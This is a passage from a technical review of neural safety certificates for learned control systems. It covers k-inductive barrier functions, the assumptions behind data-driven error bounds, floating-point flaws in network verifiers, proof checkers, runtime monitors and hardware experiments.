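- Wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)r, one step raises B by at most r.
- Wherever B(x) ≤ 0, the value of B after k steps is no higher than B(x).

Along a trajectory, B starts at or below 0 and rises by at most r per step, so through step k − 1 it is at most (k − 1)r, which is too low for an unsafe state. After k steps B is back at or below its starting value, and the argument repeats. With k = 1 the conditions reduce to the ordinary barrier conditions.

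Consider a system that moves from (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0.4x₁). Two steps multiply both coordinates by 0.8, so every trajectory shrinks in the long run. Let B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. From (0, 1), B rises from 0 to 1 at the next state, (2, 0), then falls to −0.2 at (0, 0.8). B is therefore not an ordinary barrier function, but with k = 2 and r = 1 it proves that a trajectory starting with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 never exceeds 2. (For k = 2, Wooding and colleagues point out, the one-step condition has to hold only where B ≤ 0.)

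This system also has an ordinary barrier function, |x₁| + 2|x₂| − 2. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a system is safe if and only if it has a k-inductive barrier function, and the ordinary kind is the case k = 1. Every safe system therefore has an ordinary barrier function, so raising k doesn't make more systems provably safe, but it can let a simpler function serve as the proof.

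### Certificates from five to seven recorded states

Wooding and colleagues also assume a complete dictionary and record a single noise-free trajectory. Each pair of successive states gives one sample, so a dictionary of six functions needs seven states. They then train B on points generated from the resulting model, using the counterexample loop with an SMT solver.

| System, two state variables each | Dictionary functions | States recorded | k | Hidden units | Solver | Training rounds |
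|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Z3 | 7 |
| Pendulum with a fixed controller | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | dReal | 8 |
| Exponential and trigonometric terms | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | dReal | 2 |

All three functions failed the ordinary test with k = 1. For the last system, Wooding and colleagues conclude that a solution was possible only with the k-inductive conditions. But they tested a function trained for those relaxed conditions. Training another network for the ordinary conditions would have been a fairer comparison, and an ordinary barrier function exists if the system is safe.

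A more serious problem concerns the box of states that the solver checks, in which both coordinates lie between −2 and 2. The theory assumes that the system never leaves this box. The printed equations break that assumption in all three cases:

- The polynomial system moves from (0.5, −2), a starting state, to (0.1, −2.8). This is also the first state of the recorded trajectory, which by the printed equations reaches x₂ = −113 at its sixth state.
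- The pendulum's speed nearly doubles at every step, so every trajectory from the starting set leaves the box within two steps.
- In the third system, a trajectory from (1.5, −1) leaves after 11 steps.

No condition applies outside the box, so the certificates can show only that a trajectory avoids the unsafe set until it leaves the box, and it might later return. Li and colleagues' verifier requires the next state to lie in the box, which would have exposed the problem.

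The barrier function B printed for the third system also violates the two-step condition, which requires that B not rise over two steps. From the starting state (0.5, −2), B rises from −0.151 to −0.135 in two steps. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals could explain at most 0.011 of the 0.016 difference, so the printed formula may not be the one that dReal checked. The trajectory is still harmless, because B stays below −0.11 until well after it has started to fall again.

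### How exact the data have to be

For the same system, the noise-free assumption is much stronger than it looks. In the six recorded states used as inputs to the fit, x₁ ranges only from 0.477 to 0.522. Four of the six dictionary functions depend on x₁ alone: x₁, e^(−x₁), sin² x₁ and cos² x₁. Over such a short range, a weighted sum of the other three reproduces e^(−x₁) almost perfectly.

As a result, two models can agree to within 6 × 10⁻⁸ at all the recorded states but differ by 0.375 in the next value of x₁ when x₁ = −2. Simulated data with about 16 digits can distinguish them, but measurements from an ordinary sensor could not, even though the data pass the rank test. Wooding and colleagues say their approach can be extended to noisy data, but a noise bound would give a very large uncertainty set here unless the trajectory covered more of the box.

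The k-step condition also magnifies any model error, because the solver applies the model k times in a row. If each step is off by e and the model's Lipschitz constant is K, the state after k steps can be off by

e(1 + K + … + K^(k−1)).

For the polynomial system, K is about 2.1 on the box. With k = 3, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 0.074, so a robust version would need a correspondingly larger margin.

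### The three studies side by side

| Study | Assumed about the true system | State variables | Data | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, unicycle | Lipschitz constant, linearisation, a ball that a linear controller stabilizes | 2 | Not stated; δ implies about 10¹³ samples | Convergence if the model error is below 0.0226 throughout the region |
| Hu and colleagues, exact data | Complete dictionary, known equilibrium | 3 | 50 or 300 samples | Convergence if the sampled curvature bound holds |
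| Hu and colleagues, noisy data | The same, and a noise limit of 0.01 | 2 | 50 samples | The same, for every system consistent with the data |
| Wooding and colleagues | Complete dictionary, no noise, no exit from the box | 2 | 5 to 7 states | Safety until the state leaves the box, if the solver checked the right formula |

Every true system in the table was a simulation that could start in any state and supply exact derivatives, and its equations provided the Lipschitz constants, equilibria and dictionaries. On a physical machine, an engineer would have to justify each of these separately before using the certificate.

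## What a verified certificate guarantees about the real system

No verifier can supply that justification, because a verifier works from formulas and the true system comes without one. The words "verified certificate" can therefore stand for claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The inequalities hold at the sampled states. Evaluating them at those states is enough.
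2. The inequalities hold at every state of the region for the learned model. This takes a proof from an SMT solver, an integer program or bound propagation.
3. The inequalities hold at every state for every system in the uncertainty set. This takes the same kind of proof with the margin for model error included.
4. The true system also belongs to the uncertainty set with a stated probability. This takes random data, an assumption about the noise, and often a limit on the complexity of the dynamics.
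5. The true system certainly belongs to the uncertainty set. This takes bounded noise and either a complete dictionary or a Lipschitz constant from physics with data that cover the region.

The verifier proves results only about the learned model and the uncertainty set. In the running example, it proves that V decreases along the learned model for 0 < |x| < 1, and along every system in the set for |x| between 0.25 and 0.7. The result for the set applies to the machine only if the engineer's two error bounds are correct, which the verifier does not check.

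### Two meanings of 95 per cent

Suppose a company fits one model for a fleet of 1,000 identical robots, and the model's error bound holds with 95 per cent probability over data sets. If the company repeated the procedure many times with new measurements, at least 95 per cent of the resulting uncertainty sets would contain the true system. But the company has only one data set, and the certificate holds for all 1,000 robots if the uncertainty set built from it contains the true system. Otherwise the certificate may hold for none of them, and they could all crash in the same place.

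A guarantee for 95 per cent of trajectories allows 50 of 1,000 runs to fail, even if the data had no problems.

Samari and colleagues distinguish a confidence level, which refers to the data set, from a violation probability, which refers to new cases. Some methods report both. For example, if 59 runs from random starting states all succeed, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of runs from the same distribution succeed. A system that failed in more than 5 per cent of runs would pass all 59 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. A Lipschitz constant can eliminate the violation probability, but the guarantee still has a confidence level if the samples are random.

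The probability can also refer to a single prediction. *Neural Barriers* uses conformal prediction, which takes a quantile of recent prediction errors as the bound on the next one. The target coverage in its simulations is 60 per cent. The abstract describes a method that "guarantees safety at all time", but the probability applies to each prediction, not to a whole flight. The program updates its bound ten times a second, and if the bounds failed independently, all ten in a given second would hold only 0.6 per cent of the time. Failures tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably higher. The robot can also stay safe when a bound fails, because the filter assumes the worst direction for the error.

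### Assumptions that fail, and their symptoms

Dawson and colleagues list effects that can degrade a certificate on hardware, including errors in the estimated state, delays, disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Many of these problems leave traces in the recorded motion:

| Problem | Why the guarantee fails | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed Lipschitz constant | The true system is steeper somewhere than the samples suggest | The estimate keeps rising as new data arrive |
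| Gaps in the data | The distance to the nearest sample exceeds the assumed δ | Models trained from different random weights disagree there |
| Dry friction and contact | Forces jump, so f has no Lipschitz constant | The estimated constant doubles when the sample spacing halves |
| Hidden states | x and u alone don't determine the motion | The same state and input give different derivatives, by more than the noise |
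| Delays | The current input responds to an old state | The machine oscillates where the model predicts smooth convergence |
| Estimated states | The controller evaluates h or V at the wrong state | A more accurate sensor gives a lower h than the filter computed |
| Inputs held constant between control steps | The inequality may hold only at the start of each step | h dips between steps, and less so at a higher control rate |
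| Wear | f changes after the measurements | The prediction error on the same task grows over weeks |
| A new controller | The machine reaches states and inputs that the data lack | The prediction error jumps after an update, despite a low test error |

Closer sampling doesn't help when a joint has dry friction. Suppose the friction makes the joint's acceleration jump by 0.6 when its velocity changes sign. Two samples a distance s apart on either side of the jump give an estimate of 0.6/s for the Lipschitz constant K_f. The covering distance δ is at least s/2, so the product K_f δ in the covering bound stays at 0.3 or more, however small s is.

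Input delay can invalidate a certificate's guarantee even when the learned model is exact. Suppose the model in the running example is the true system and the controller is u = −2x. The certificate V = x²/2 proves that the state converges to zero, but zero becomes unstable if the input acts more than 0.60 units of time late. Raising the gain from 2 to 5, which shrank the final interval in the robust analysis, lowers the tolerable delay to 0.28. If there is no delay but the input is held constant between control steps, the gain of 5 no longer stabilizes the system once the steps are longer than 0.41.

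Even the robust filter can fail if the state estimate is wrong. With h = 0.49 − x² and α = 1, this filter keeps every system in the uncertainty set within |x| ≤ 0.7, provided it receives the exact value of x. Suppose the sensor reads 0.05 too low and the controller's proposed input stays at zero. When the true state reaches 0.7, the filter evaluates its condition at 0.65 and returns u = −0.887. The true state then moves outward at a rate of 0.10, and beyond 0.7 no admissible input can bring it back.

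A stricter barrier condition can allow for errors in the state estimate. According to Dawson and colleagues, it requires a bound on the estimation error, as well as the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function h and of the terms in its rate of change. They point out that barrier functions meeting this condition are harder to find, and in 2022 they knew of no published method for learning one.

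### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

The proof about the learned model can also be wrong, because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited rounding in image classifiers to find misclassified images that a verifier had ruled out. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then used the verifier to find the allowed image that came closest to altering the answer, and added random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until rounding altered it.

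A verifier can also correctly bound a network in exact arithmetic but be wrong about the network as it runs on a machine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted sums like the one above in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and used their results to switch its answers. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly in double precision but only 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another changed its answers depending on the order of additions. On a graphics processor, it behaved normally on batches of ten images but gave wrong answers on single images.

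Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the precision trigger and the hardest of the three order triggers.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that cancel in this way, so someone would have to build such a network on purpose. The usual rounding errors are tiny compared with a margin of 0.1 for model error, but they matter where an inequality is nearly tight, especially near the target, where the required decrease can be below 10⁻⁶. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could regain soundness by using the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the deployed network. This requires hardware that always performs the operations in the same order.

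Solver tolerances also weaken the claim near the target. For a valid certificate, the maximum in the mixed-integer check is exactly zero, but a solver may return 3 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer who accepts anything up to 10⁻⁶ has proved only a looser decrease condition, under which V may stop falling at about 10⁻⁶/κ. The looser condition is harmless if the engineer reports it. It is more serious if a rounding error makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real violation.

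### What a proof checker adds

A mature neural network verifier is so complex that proving its code correct would be "close to infeasible", according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). The verifier can instead output a proof of its result for a much simpler program to check.

A list λ of non-negative weights with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0 proves that the linear constraints Ax ≤ b have no solution. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results gives 0 ≤ λᵀb, which is false. For x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2, weights of 1 and 1 give 0 ≤ −1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that does this arithmetic in exact fractions, so the result doesn't depend on the solver's tolerances.

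A proof checker can be subject to the same floating-point errors as the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker inside Marabou, an SMT-based network verifier, uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids floating-point instability and whose core has been proved correct.

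*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network, its 32-bit rounding and the checks on it inside the proof assistant Lean. One of its examples is a neural controller with a Lyapunov function. A short refinement stage with ten candidate counterexamples took about 1,212 seconds in Lean, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The paper also reports an upper bound of 0.187 on the training loss over a small box. A positive loss marks a violation, so this bound does not prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold there. The proof does not cover code that runs on graphics processors.

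No checker can establish the bound on the error f − φ. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to use verified properties of a network in a proof about a whole system. In the theorem prover Imandra, these properties are entered as axioms. An engineer would have to enter the error bound as an axiom too, but no verifier would have proved it.

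### Checks while the machine runs

A machine visits only a small part of its state space, so a program can check the certificate just ahead of it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built such a monitor for ReLU barrier functions. At each control step:

1. The monitor uses the model to compute a region containing every state that the machine could reach within a set time under any admissible input.
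2. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the boundary h = 0.
3. It checks the barrier condition in the linear piece of the network found there, then in the neighbouring pieces within reach.
4. If a check fails, a fallback controller takes over.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables. Before the runs, SEEV, the region-enumeration method, was used to try to check four barrier networks in full. It verified two in 50 and 253 seconds, refuted one in 6 seconds, and had not finished the last after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds.

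For the refuted network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. An invalid certificate can therefore go unnoticed for a long time if the lookahead is too short.

The monitor's soundness proof holds only if every check finishes within one control interval, so a low average check time isn't enough. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may react too late near the boundary. The monitor also uses the model to predict the reachable states, so with a learned model it needs the same margin for error as any other check.

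The engineer can test the error bound by comparing measured derivatives with the model's predictions. If the difference exceeds ε plus the largest possible measurement error, the true system is outside the uncertainty set. A small difference supports the bound only at the state and input where it was measured.

Suppose wear reduces the motor's gain in the running example from 0.9 to 0.8. Full input can then hold the state only up to 0.6, so the robust filter's set |x| ≤ 0.7 is no longer safe. For negative inputs, the model error is now 0.2 + 0.2|u|, but the bound is still 0.2 + 0.1|u|. With sensors like those in the section on error bounds, the measurement error can reach 0.063. Even if the readings are exact, the alarm sounds only when |u| exceeds 0.63, so the wear would go unnoticed if the inputs stayed small.

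If the controller keeps proposing zero input, the filter first requires such a strong input near x = 0.55. The state passes 0.6 about a quarter of a time unit later. A fallback brings the state back if it applies full input before the state passes 0.6.

A Simplex architecture combines a main controller with a trusted backup. The evidence for trusting the backup should not depend on the same learned model, and the backup has to take over while the machine is still in a state the backup can handle. Braking may be enough for a slow wheeled robot, but an aircraft has no equally simple option.

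### Evidence from hardware

The Segway and quadrotor experiments in earlier sections showed that better models, and corrections learned from data, can improve control on physical machines. Two more recent papers tested safety filters with learned dynamics on hardware.

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters the velocity commands sent to a humanoid robot with 23 motorised joints. The filter ignores the joints and treats the robot as a point with a heading that moves at the commanded velocity. A network trained on about six minutes of walking predicts how the actual motion differs from this model, including the random variation. The filter then changes the velocity command so that the expected value of the barrier function h does not fall too fast.

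In tests with one fixed obstacle, the robot hit it when following the planned path without a filter. With a filter that ignored the model error, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the learned correction, it passed without contact. Outdoors, it also avoided people while a user steered it towards them with a joystick.

Their theorem bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. It requires an upper limit on the variance of h, and they used the largest value in their data. The theorem covers only the sampling instants. They leave a rigorous analysis of several obstacles to future work. For longer runs, the bounds on successive blocks of K steps add up. In their simulation a block lasts 0.1 seconds, so a risk bound of 1 per cent per block reaches 100 per cent after ten seconds, which is uninformative.

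*Neural Barriers* tested its method on a 38-gram quadrotor, which flew a figure of eight in a 7.6-metre-per-second wind and kept a safe distance from two obstacles. The program learned the wind's effect during the flight, without prior training. It retrained the model twice a second, while the filter ran 100 times a second.

Both papers use a barrier function based on a simple distance formula, so neither had to train or verify a neural one. The Segway's barrier function was also hand-designed, and the quadrotor's contraction metric still violated its conditions at some states. None of these experiments tests a verified neural certificate together with an error bound established on the machine. They are good evidence that learned corrections help, but little evidence about whether the full chain of proof holds on hardware.

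### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

Dawson and colleagues present certificates as an answer to concerns about the safety of learned controllers. A conditional proof can support that view because the engineer can measure and monitor the size of the model error instead of having to check infinitely many trajectories. If the machine later misbehaves, the engineer has a short list of assumptions to examine. The verifier also finds mistakes, such as violations that a million training samples missed.

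The opposing worry is that people will remember the proof but forget the condition it depends on. The abstract of *Neural Barriers* mentions Lipschitz assumptions and a probability bound, but not that the simulations aim for 60 per cent coverage. A proof can also encourage people to skip tests or run a machine closer to its limits, where a wrong error bound does the most damage. When the certificate's loss also trains the dynamics model, it can push the model toward errors that make the proof succeed.

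A conditional guarantee is useful if the engineer reports the condition as a number and tests it on the machine. For the path-following unicycle, the condition is a model error below 0.0226. Another engineer can try to refute that bound with measurements, but only if it is reported along with the claim that the unicycle is stable.
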